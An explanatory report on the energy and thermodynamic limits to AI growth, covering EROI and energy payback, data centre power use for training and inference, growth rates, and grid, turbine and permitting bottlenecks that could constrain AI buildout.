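# Energy and thermodynamic limits on the growth of AI

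## What do energy payback and a self-sustaining AI economy mean?

Data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, use electricity for training (the computation that produces a model) and inference (the computation that runs it). Making the chips, the buildings and the power plants that supply them also took energy. Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to deliver as much energy as its construction used. A self-sustaining AI economy is a hypothetical automated economy that builds, powers and repairs its own power plants, factories, robots and computers, without human labour or outside supplies of energy and goods. Both ideas are relevant to whether energy limits the growth of AI, but people can mean quite different things by that question, and the role of energy payback depends on which they mean.

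### Energy, power and growth

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. The basic unit of energy is the joule, and one watt of power is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A ten-watt LED bulb uses a watt-hour in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules). The average American household uses about 10,500 kWh of electricity a year, according to *Energy use in homes* by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that averages 1.2 kilowatts.

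Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre running in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, can supply its computing hardware with about 1.04 gigawatts (billions of watts). The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average. A site may run well below its capacity, but if the New Carlisle hardware ran at full capacity for a year, it would use about 9 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours). According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts.

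A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), an average of about 19 terawatts. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA. Their 55 gigawatts equal about 0.3% of the total energy supply, but that comparison is a bit unfair because the 55 gigawatts are electricity and the 19 terawatts are mostly raw fuel.

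Growth needs a measure too. Something that grows at a continuous rate *g* doubles every 0.69/*g* years, 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that pace it would double in about 41 years. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of essays on how fast a fully automated economy could expand, works with rates near 0.8 a year, which means a doubling in ten months. (A continuous rate of 0.8 is a good deal more than "80% a year", since each month's growth adds to the next month's. After twelve months such an economy would be 2.2 times its original size.)

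### What the laws of thermodynamics forbid, and what they allow

Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy can change form but its total never changes. Under the second law, every real conversion makes energy less useful, because some of it ends up as heat at the temperature of the surroundings, and no machine can turn that heat fully back into work.

An isolated system is one that neither energy nor matter can enter or leave, such as a data centre sealed in a perfectly insulated box with a generator and a charged battery. The chips drain the battery and turn its electricity into heat. All the energy is still in the box, by the first law of thermodynamics, but by the second law it is no longer usable. A generator that runs on heat needs somewhere colder to send it, and before long everything in the box is equally warm. A cleverer AI could get more computation out of the battery but could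 not refill it.

If we put a solar panel on the outside of the box and let the waste heat escape to the sky, the chips can run for as long as the Sun shines. The system can also grow, because some of the panel's electricity can go into making a second panel. If a panel delivers ten times the energy used to make it, the extra energy comes from the Sun, so the panel is not a perpetual motion machine.

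Fuel also provides energy that people didn't have to supply, for as long as it lasts. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme under the International Energy Agency, includes a worked example for coal. A kilogram of coal holds about 25 MJ. Mining it, delivering it and building its share of the power plant take about 2.4 MJ. The plant turns 34% of the coal's energy into 8.6 MJ of electricity and loses the rest as heat. Even with that loss, the electricity is about three and a half times the energy people put in, which doesn't include the energy already in the coal.

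*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) attributes the importance of energy for long-run growth to the second law of thermodynamics. An economy can recycle copper or steel, but it cannot completely recycle energy, so it ultimately depends on stocks of fuel and on flows such as sunlight. The stocks shrink as the economy uses them, and the flows supply only a limited amount of energy each day.

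### Payback, EROI and net energy

The embodied energy of a thing is all the energy used to make and install it, from raw materials onward. If a solar panel has an embodied energy of 100 MJ and yields 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is 100 divided by 10, or ten days.

Suppose the panel lasts 100 days. It delivers 1,000 MJ over its life, ten times the energy that went into it, and this ratio is its energy return on investment, or EROI. Its net energy, the output minus the investment, is 900 MJ. EROI and payback time are tied together. Write *E* for the embodied energy, *P* for the energy delivered per day, *L* for the lifetime and *T* for the payback time:

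$$\text{EROI} = \frac{P \times L}{E} = \frac{L}{E/P} = \frac{L}{T}$$

Lifetime EROI is lifetime divided by payback time, here 100 days divided by 10 days, or 10. Real panels lose some output as they age and need a little energy for upkeep. The solar energy textbook from TU Delft accounts for both by calculating payback time as all the energy invested over the system's life divided by its average annual yield.

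Panels with the same payback time can have very different EROIs. If the panel in the example failed after 20 days, its payback time would still be ten days, but its EROI would be 2. If it failed after ten days, it would have produced just enough energy to build its replacement. Payback time measures how soon a panel returns the energy used to build it, and so how soon the owner can put that energy into another panel, while EROI measures how many times over the panel returns that energy in its lifetime.

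For a whole energy sector, net energy is what remains for other uses after the sector has taken what it needs to maintain and expand itself. If the sector only replaces worn-out equipment, the remaining share is 1 − 1/EROI. That share is 95% at an EROI of 20 and 90% at 10, but it falls to 50% at 2 and 9% at 1.1. Energy analysts call the steep drop at low EROI the net energy cliff. The danger is that a society might spend so much of its energy on getting energy that it has too little for anything else. No one has established where that danger starts, and the estimates of a minimum EROI that Lemoine collects range from 1.1 to 15.

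Published figures for payback and EROI also depend heavily on whether the analyst counts output as delivered energy or primary energy. Delivered energy is the electricity itself. Primary energy is the fuel or heat that a power plant would need to generate it, which is much larger because roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. IEA PVPS gives figures for a typical silicon solar installation, where one square metre delivers 26,400 MJ of electricity over 30 years for an investment of 3,130 MJ of primary energy. Dividing the first by the second gives an EROI of about 8.5. But a grid that relies on burning fuel turns only about 30% of its primary energy into electricity, so it would need some 88,000 MJ of primary energy to match the panel's output.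 Counted that way, the EROI is 28, and the payback time falls from about three and a half years to just over one.

Neither figure is wrong, but both have limitations. The 8.5 is electricity output divided by fuel input, and with these mixed units an EROI of 1 no longer marks the point where a power source breaks even. The 28 uses consistent units, but it depends on the efficiency of the grid that the panel feeds. On a grid twice as efficient, the same panel would have an EROI of 14.

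An economy that ran only on solar electricity would have no fuel-burning grid for comparison, so it would need to compare the electricity its panels produce with the electricity needed to make them. If the factories behind that square metre used only grid electricity, their 3,130 MJ of primary energy would have been about 940 MJ of electricity, and the return would be 28 after all. If they burned all 3,130 MJ directly for heat, electric furnaces would need roughly that much electricity to replace it, and the return would be close to 8.5. Real factories use both grid electricity and fuel, so the figure for an all-electric economy probably lies between the two.

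Energy payback also depends on which inputs the analyst counts. IEA PVPS recommends including the energy used to produce every material and part in the supply chain, and leaving out items normally recorded only as money, such as insurance. This is a sensible rule for comparing one kind of power plant with another. It also leaves out the workers, which makes little difference when they are people, who would eat whether or not anyone built a solar farm, but matters more once they are robots.

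### Three readings of the question

Whether an AI must produce as much energy as was used to build and run it in order to keep growing depends on the kind of AI.

A question about energy limits could be about AI as it exists now, which buys its power from the human economy. People and companies build the power plants and supply the fuel and the energy used to make the equipment. A data centre is one more customer, like an aluminium smelter. The question is then whether suppliers can provide enough electricity where and when data centres need it. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and slightly more than Japan uses today.

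The question could also be whether a business earns enough to cover its power bill. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kWh, running the New Carlisle hardware at full power for a year would cost about $730 million. The owner would have to earn that back from customers, along with the cost of the chips and everything else. TU Delft's textbook distinguishes energy payback from economic payback. A product can achieve one without the other. A disposable battery takes far more energy to make than it will ever deliver, but people buy it because a little electricity where they need it is worth a lot to them. Writing about automation uses "payback" in both senses. *The AI industrial explosion* gives a humanoid robot a payback time of about six weeks, but this is financial payback, based on a robot that would cost $30,000 and do work worth $260,000 a year.

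The most demanding version concerns an automated economy that must build its own energy supply. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The automated economy in *The AI industrial explosion* still includes people, who consume part of the output. In both cases machines do all the work of production, so growth is limited by how fast the stock of machines can reproduce itself.

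Such an economy has no outside customer or supplier to absorb an energy loss, so its energy accounts have to include everything. The earlier panel takes 100 MJ to build and yields 10 MJ a day. Suppose its share of the energy used to build the robots, factories and chips that made it is another 50 MJ. The payback time then rises from 10 days to 15. If the AI also uses 4 MJ of each day's output for its own computation, only 6 MJ a day is left for expansion, and the panel needs 25 days to supply the energy for the next one. These numbers are invented, but any AI in this position has to divide its electricity between computation and growth.

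In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, disagree by decades about how close such an economy is. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back more by poor "brains" than by poor bodies, and brains are improving quickly. Lee worries about upkeep, and imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. His point is about cost, but it also applies to energy. If a robot lasts a week instead of several years, the energy used to make it is spread over much less work, so each panel it installs takes longer to pay back the energy invested in it.

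## How much energy do AI systems use, and how fast is that growing?

A short exchange with a chatbot uses about as much electricity as an LED bulb does in a few minutes. The world's AI chips and their supporting equipment need about as much power as New York State does at peak demand. Both figures are sound, but relating them requires knowing how the chips are used, and the companies that run them publish little about that.

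### From the chip to the building

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, or on similar chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in a frontier AI data centre at peak operation. The rest powers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips, as well as the switches that connect servers and the building's cooling and lighting. Some electricity is also lost in converting the grid's supply to the voltages that chips use.

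Engineers measure the building's share with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. At 1.2, about 83 of every 100 watts reach the computing equipment and the building takes 17. If the GPUs get 40 of the 83, the other 43 go to the rest of the servers and the network. (This split is rough. Epoch's 40% is for a site at peak operation, while operators usually quote PUE as an average over the year.)

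Lowering a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by a quarter, but a company can only do that once. Mytton (2026) notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI labs started out in modern cloud data centres, so they have already had most of that saving.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat in a small space. By 2027, a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. Modern sites remove this heat by running a liquid coolant through metal plates in the servers, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI. The coolant passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

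### Training a model

A recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Ostrovsky calculates that everyone on Earth, doing one operation a second, would need about 400 million years to match this.

The energy for such a run is fairly easy to estimate. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws up to about 1,000 watts and can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips never sustain their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose they reach 40% of it, a reasonable utilisation for a large run. The run then needs

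$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 2.25 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

or about 31 million chip-hours. At one kilowatt each, the chips use 31 gigawatt-hours (GWh, billions of watt-hours). To cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.5, which matches the 40% share above. That brings the total to about 77 GWh. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the run in 13 days while drawing 250 megawatts (millions of watts). The same energy would supply 7,300 American households for a year, or keep the hardware at New Carlisle going at full power for about three days.

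The estimate becomes about 100 GWh at 30% utilisation, or about 120 GWh with Nvidia's older H100 chip, which uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the B200 does twice as fast, could nearly halve the total. It would also be lower if the chips drew less than their full rated power, as they sometimes do.

According to Ostrovsky, the final training run of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as it takes to power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That amount depends on what counts as the town's energy. Electricity for the residents' homes comes to about 17 GWh. If petrol, heating fuel and the energy that shops and factories use on the residents' behalf are included, each American accounts for roughly 75,000 kWh a year and the town for about 300 GWh.

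The larger figure must be nearer the truth. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which had the computing power of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The site would draw about 350 megawatts at full power, by the method above. It would use 17 GWh in two days, which is far too short for a frontier training run, and 300 GWh in about five weeks. So the published figure and the worked example are consistent if training Grok 4 took a few times 10²⁶ operations.

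Developers use far more computation on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release than on the final training run. According to Ostrovsky's figures for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of each company's spending on computing for research and development. If energy use is proportional to spending, a 77 GWh final run would be part of a programme that used more than 300 GWh.

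### From a chatbot's reply to an agent's task

Inference now uses more energy than training, according to the IEA. A single text reply uses little energy. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

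These figures are higher than the training example would suggest. A reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, which would use only about 0.08 Wh at the efficiency of the 77 GWh run. One reason for the gap is that a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Serving many users in one batch reduces the energy per reply, because a single fetch is then enough for all of them.

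Text replies use only a small share of data centres' electricity, even in very large numbers. The IEA considers a case of ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, at a generous 1 Wh each. These would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in a slide presentation also called *Key questions on energy and AI*, says that the electricity data centres use today would let AI write more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. At 0.3 Wh a reply, it would be enough for about 740 replies a day for each of some six billion adults.

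The new data centres therefore cannot be just for producing chatbot answers for people to read. Other uses take far more energy per request. A high-resolution image may need ten times as much as a short text query, and a video hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. The IEA particularly emphasises agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program.

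The IEA estimates that a plain-text query uses 0.05 to 0.31 Wh, depending on the model. It puts an agent that reasons at length before each step at 50 Wh, 160 to 1,000 times as much. OODA Loop's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites another estimate, about 600 times as much.

Part of the difference is that an agent calls the model repeatedly. The IEA assumes four to six calls per task, which explains only a factor of about five. Each call must also use roughly thirty times as much energy as a plain reply, or more, mainly because it involves more text. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token of that chain requires further computation. An agent also has to read more. By its fifth call, it may be processing the original request, several files, tool outputs and its own earlier attempts. It may then check its work, find a mistake and start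 again.

The number of replies a person can read in a day limits chatbot use. Agents mostly remove that limit because they can work all night unattended, and one person can start several at once.

The 50 Wh figure covers only the GPUs. With the 2.5 multiplier for everything else in the building, a task would take about 125 Wh, as much as 200 short chatbot messages. The IEA estimated the figure by taking the electricity that one freely downloadable model used in a standard test and scaling it up by the number of tokens an agent would need, rather than by measuring a working agent. A commercial system might use much less energy, and per-task figures go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy per Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the twelve months to May 2025.

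Ten billion agent tasks a day at 125 Wh each would use about 456 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres use now, compared with 3.6 TWh a year for the IEA's ten billion text queries a day. Forecasting AI's electricity use therefore requires knowing how many tasks of each kind people will run. The companies that have published figures for a single query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other uses, or how energy per query will change as agents become common.

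### How much AI uses in total

Without such disclosures, researchers estimate the total from indirect evidence. The IEA starts with server shipments and Epoch with chip sales, and both study satellite images of construction sites. Even the largest companies' overall electricity use has to be partly estimated. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta used about 110 TWh in their data centres in 2024, but the IEA had to infer the figure for Amazon's cloud business from data on water use.

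The IEA estimates that all data centres together used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. This estimate excludes cryptocurrency mining, which uses perhaps another 150 to 200 TWh. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, that exclusion is the main reason the Energy Institute's figure for data centres is higher.

Electricity use grew much faster at AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of specialised AI chips. It rose by 50% in 2025, the IEA reports. In April 2026 the IEA projected that these centres would use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. Their 2025 use therefore can't have been much above 155 TWh, an average of about 18 gigawatts.

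Epoch AI gives a higher estimate than the IEA, about 30 gigawatts for all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. This is the capacity at the end of a year of very fast growth, meaning the power that the chips and their supporting equipment would draw if they all ran at full load. If capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged only about 22 gigawatts over the year. Some chips were also idle or waiting for a data centre to house them, and others were in data centres that the IEA does not class as AI-focused. After allowing for these differences, the two estimates are fairly close.

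Data centres as a whole also draw much less power than their capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports from the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026, published in November, that the world's data centres now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts. Their average draw in 2025 was 55 gigawatts. Even with another year's growth, they would be drawing only a little over half their capacity. Multiplying an announced capacity by the hours in a year will therefore overstate electricity use, possibly by a factor of two.

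The same Outlook tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites. Their capacity reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when construction is complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These capacities are inferred and exclude the many AI chips in smaller or older buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites, which Epoch estimates hold 44% of the world's AI computing power.

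### How fast the power is growing

The growth rate depends on which data centres are included. In one year, electricity use rose by 17% for all data centres and by 50% for AI-focused ones. According to Ostrovsky, the power that AI data centres need roughly doubles every year. The IEA's 93 sites grew tenfold in 24 months, doubling about every seven months. The rates differ because large AI sites are new and started from almost nothing, while the total includes a large amount of older computing that hardly grows.

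The power capacity of the computing hardware in whichever AI data centre is largest at the time has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is a continuous growth rate of about 0.83 a year, close to the rates that *The AI industrial explosion* uses for a whole economy, but it describes only the largest single building or campus.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest sites has doubled every seven months. Their power has doubled only every ten months, because each generation of chips does more operations with the same energy. At these rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computation per watt must have risen by about 43% a year. Epoch's separate measurements of AI hardware show a similar improvement of about 40% a year, and the IEA gives 30 to 40%.

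For the same reason, the largest site by power may not be the largest by computation. New Carlisle leads Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking by power, but Epoch ranks Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, first in computing capacity, presumably because its chips perform more computation per watt.

Better chips have not reduced AI's total energy use, because developers have used them to train larger models and serve more people. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled in the past year, according to the IEA, and many of those users have moved on to the tasks that need the most energy.

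### AI's share of the world's energy

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh, or about 0.5% of that. Running Epoch's 30 gigawatts at full power all year would use 263 TWh, or 0.9%. The true share for 2025 is probably between these two figures. The United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity. According to Ostrovsky, AI uses a few percent of the country's electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

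Electricity made up 23% of final energy consumption in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). (Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol in a car or electricity in a house, so it excludes the heat that power plants lose.) AI therefore uses between 0.1% and 0.2% of all final energy.

Even from so small a share, AI's electricity use would equal the world's current total after only about seven and a half doublings. That would happen around 2033 at one doubling a year, or around 2038 at the 50% growth that the IEA found for 2025. Nobody forecasts this. The calculation shows only that the present growth cannot last much more than a decade unless the world's electricity supply also starts growing much faster.

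Official projections show growth in AI's energy use slowing almost immediately. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that all data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the World Energy Outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, slightly more than the 950 TWh that the IEA projected in April. AI-optimised sites account for about three-quarters of the increase, which would bring their use to about 540 TWh. That is about three and a half times what they used in 2025, or growth of 28% a year, compared with their recent growth of 50%.

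Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The IEA expects the whole world to add only about 90 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, partly because it expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back construction for several years.

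## Will electricity supply limit AI growth in the next few years?

Over the next few years, a shortage of power lines and turbines is much more likely to limit AI growth than a shortage of energy. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, after adding 5,000 in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Many of the new plants will be solar and wind farms, whose average output is well below their rated capacity. Even if all the new plants averaged a fifth of their rating, each year's additions would supply 240 gigawatts. Data centres of all kinds should add about 120 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade, as Tom's Hardware reports from the World Energy Outlook, or roughly 30 gigawatts a year.

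Getting the electricity to a particular data centre on time is harder, though. A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but the IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Data centres also cluster, so in some states and cities they already use 20 to 30% of the electricity. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin attributes the shortage to local bottlenecks rather than an absolute lack of electricity.

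### What a new data centre has to wait for

The longest wait is usually for a grid connection. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes the process in the United States. The grid operator first simulates power flow at peak demand with the new site included. If any line or transformer would overload, the utility has to work out the cost of an upgrade, which it then builds if the developer accepts the bill. If the developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed an upgrade that nobody will now build.

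Joining the queue for a grid connection costs little, and the grid operator processes requests in the order they arrive. Developers therefore apply early, sometimes in several places for the same project, and have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

Data centres can wait even longer for a grid connection, five to ten years in many jurisdictions according to the IEA. Latitude Media's *Global grid congestion puts 20% of data center projects at risk* (2025) reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, and ten in the Netherlands. Dublin's grid operator stopped signing connection agreements with data centres until 2028. These are the worst places, and developers can build elsewhere. In 2025 the IEA compared the planned sites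 with local grid conditions and found that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity planned for construction by 2030.

Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between the power line and the building, take two to three years to arrive. A developer can order them while the connection study is under way, so they delay a site only if everything else is ready before they arrive.

A developer that generates its own power can avoid the connection queue but usually needs gas turbines. Large turbines now take more than five years from order to delivery and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The average wait in 2021 was about two years. Customers ordered about 103 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, but the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 a year. GE Vernova, one of the three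 largest, expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). That is more than five years of production at the 24 gigawatts a year the company plans to reach by 2028. Its average price per kilowatt will be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

Turbine manufacturers are wary of building more factories for AI demand, because the factories could stand idle if AI companies changed their plans. According to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026), the manufacturers' shares fell in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need much less energy. The manufacturers are mostly getting more out of their existing factories instead, for example by running them around the clock. Even so, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects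 waits for turbines to start falling by 2027.

The limits set by permits and local consent are harder to quantify. Epoch AI notes that American federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to matter less in the current political climate. Local opposition may matter more. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the tightening constraints in the United States.

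### How much power will the largest training runs need?

The computation used in the largest AI training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the availability of four things that might limit this growth, then calculated the largest run they would allow.

| Possible constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
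|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time per training step | (set by chips and network) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as many operations. But by 2030, chips should be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic should double that efficiency, and training should last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power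 as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts.

Epoch then estimated how much power one company could get. It expected American data centres to have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 60 gigawatts going to uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 gigawatts. The run was therefore feasible, but with little power to spare. Epoch concluded that power would probably be the first constraint to stop growth, followed by chip production.

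AI's total power capacity has grown much faster than Epoch estimated in 2024. Epoch expected American AI data centres to reach 30 gigawatts only in 2030. The world's AI chips already needed about that much at the end of 2025, and at least half of it was probably in the United States.

Grok 4's training run, at a few times 10²⁶ operations in July 2025, was on or above the study's trend, but a recent frontier run of around 10²⁶ is well below it. Fourfold growth a year from there would give less than 3 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2030. A shortage of power can't explain the smaller run, since the New Carlisle site could supply the energy for 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Developers are choosing to use most of their computation for other work, such as experiments and serving users.

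Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, made a later forecast in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). By then the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts. They divided 4- to 5-fold annual growth in training computation by the expected improvements in efficiency and by the growth in the length of runs, which they put at only 10 to 20% a year because developers don't want to wait for results. On this forecast, power grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, and the largest run draws 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI says the forecast did not model supply limits in any detail, so it describes what developers would want if the trends continued.

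The record power supply for a single AI site is now about one gigawatt and has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, it would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030. A whole company's supply could reach those levels sooner. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

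### The case that power is a weak constraint

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that people worried too much about power. It assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and considers possible sources. Much of its argument is that the chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay extra for electricity.

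The IEA's figures also show that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. A cutting-edge centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 to $50 billion for a gigawatt. Written off over five years, that is $8 to $10 billion a year. Electricity at 8 cents per kWh adds about $700 million a year. Tripling the price of power would raise the total by only about 15%, while leaving the finished site idle for a month would waste about as much money as a year's electricity costs.

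This is why some companies get power in ways that an ordinary utility would consider unreasonable. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines at its Memphis site because the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts when the site opened. It ran some of them before it had permits. Other developers are buying refurbished jet engines to generate power.

Epoch expects gas to provide a large part of the 100 gigawatts. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. Most of these will go to other customers, but AI companies could outbid some of them. Data centres account for only about a quarter of the demand for Siemens Energy's turbines, according to The Insider's *Из-за ИИ-бума европейские покупатели платят за место в многолетних очередях*, so there is some room to do this. But Siemens Energy has deliberately held back some capacity from data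 centres willing to pay more for early delivery, because it does not want to depend on a single kind of customer.

Solar panels are easier to get than turbines. If the United States kept installing 40 gigawatts a year, it would add 200 gigawatts in five years, but Epoch reduces this to 40 gigawatts of usable supply for data centres. The main delays are in permits, installation and grid connection, so a developer could save time by building panels, batteries and some backup gas next to the data centre without connecting to the grid. Epoch cites a proposal that estimates the potential in the American Southwest at more than 1,000 gigawatts and the building time at about two years. When it wrote, Epoch knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar. Two gigawatts of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and the batteries would have to last through the night.

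Data centres could also use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hottest afternoons, when air conditioning use is highest, and much of that equipment sits idle for the rest of the year. If data centres agreed to use less power during those hours, the grid could supply more of them without new plants. A study that Epoch cites found that the grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, in partial cuts spread over about 85 hours. With cuts of 1%, it could supply 126 gigawatts.

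Epoch warns that these figures may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried anything like this at that scale. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. But data centre companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making cuts compulsory if too few volunteered.

Finally, a company that can't get enough power in one place could divide the work among several sites. This is easy for inference, as each reply needs only a small part of a data centre. Training is harder because all the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the same model. But Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they resort to spreading training out like this.

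Epoch concludes that power shortages will add months to construction times, not years.

### Why on-site gas needs so many turbines

The IEA is less optimistic. Its April 2026 report finds that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips have worsened since the year before, and that a data centre running on its own gas turbines needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses.

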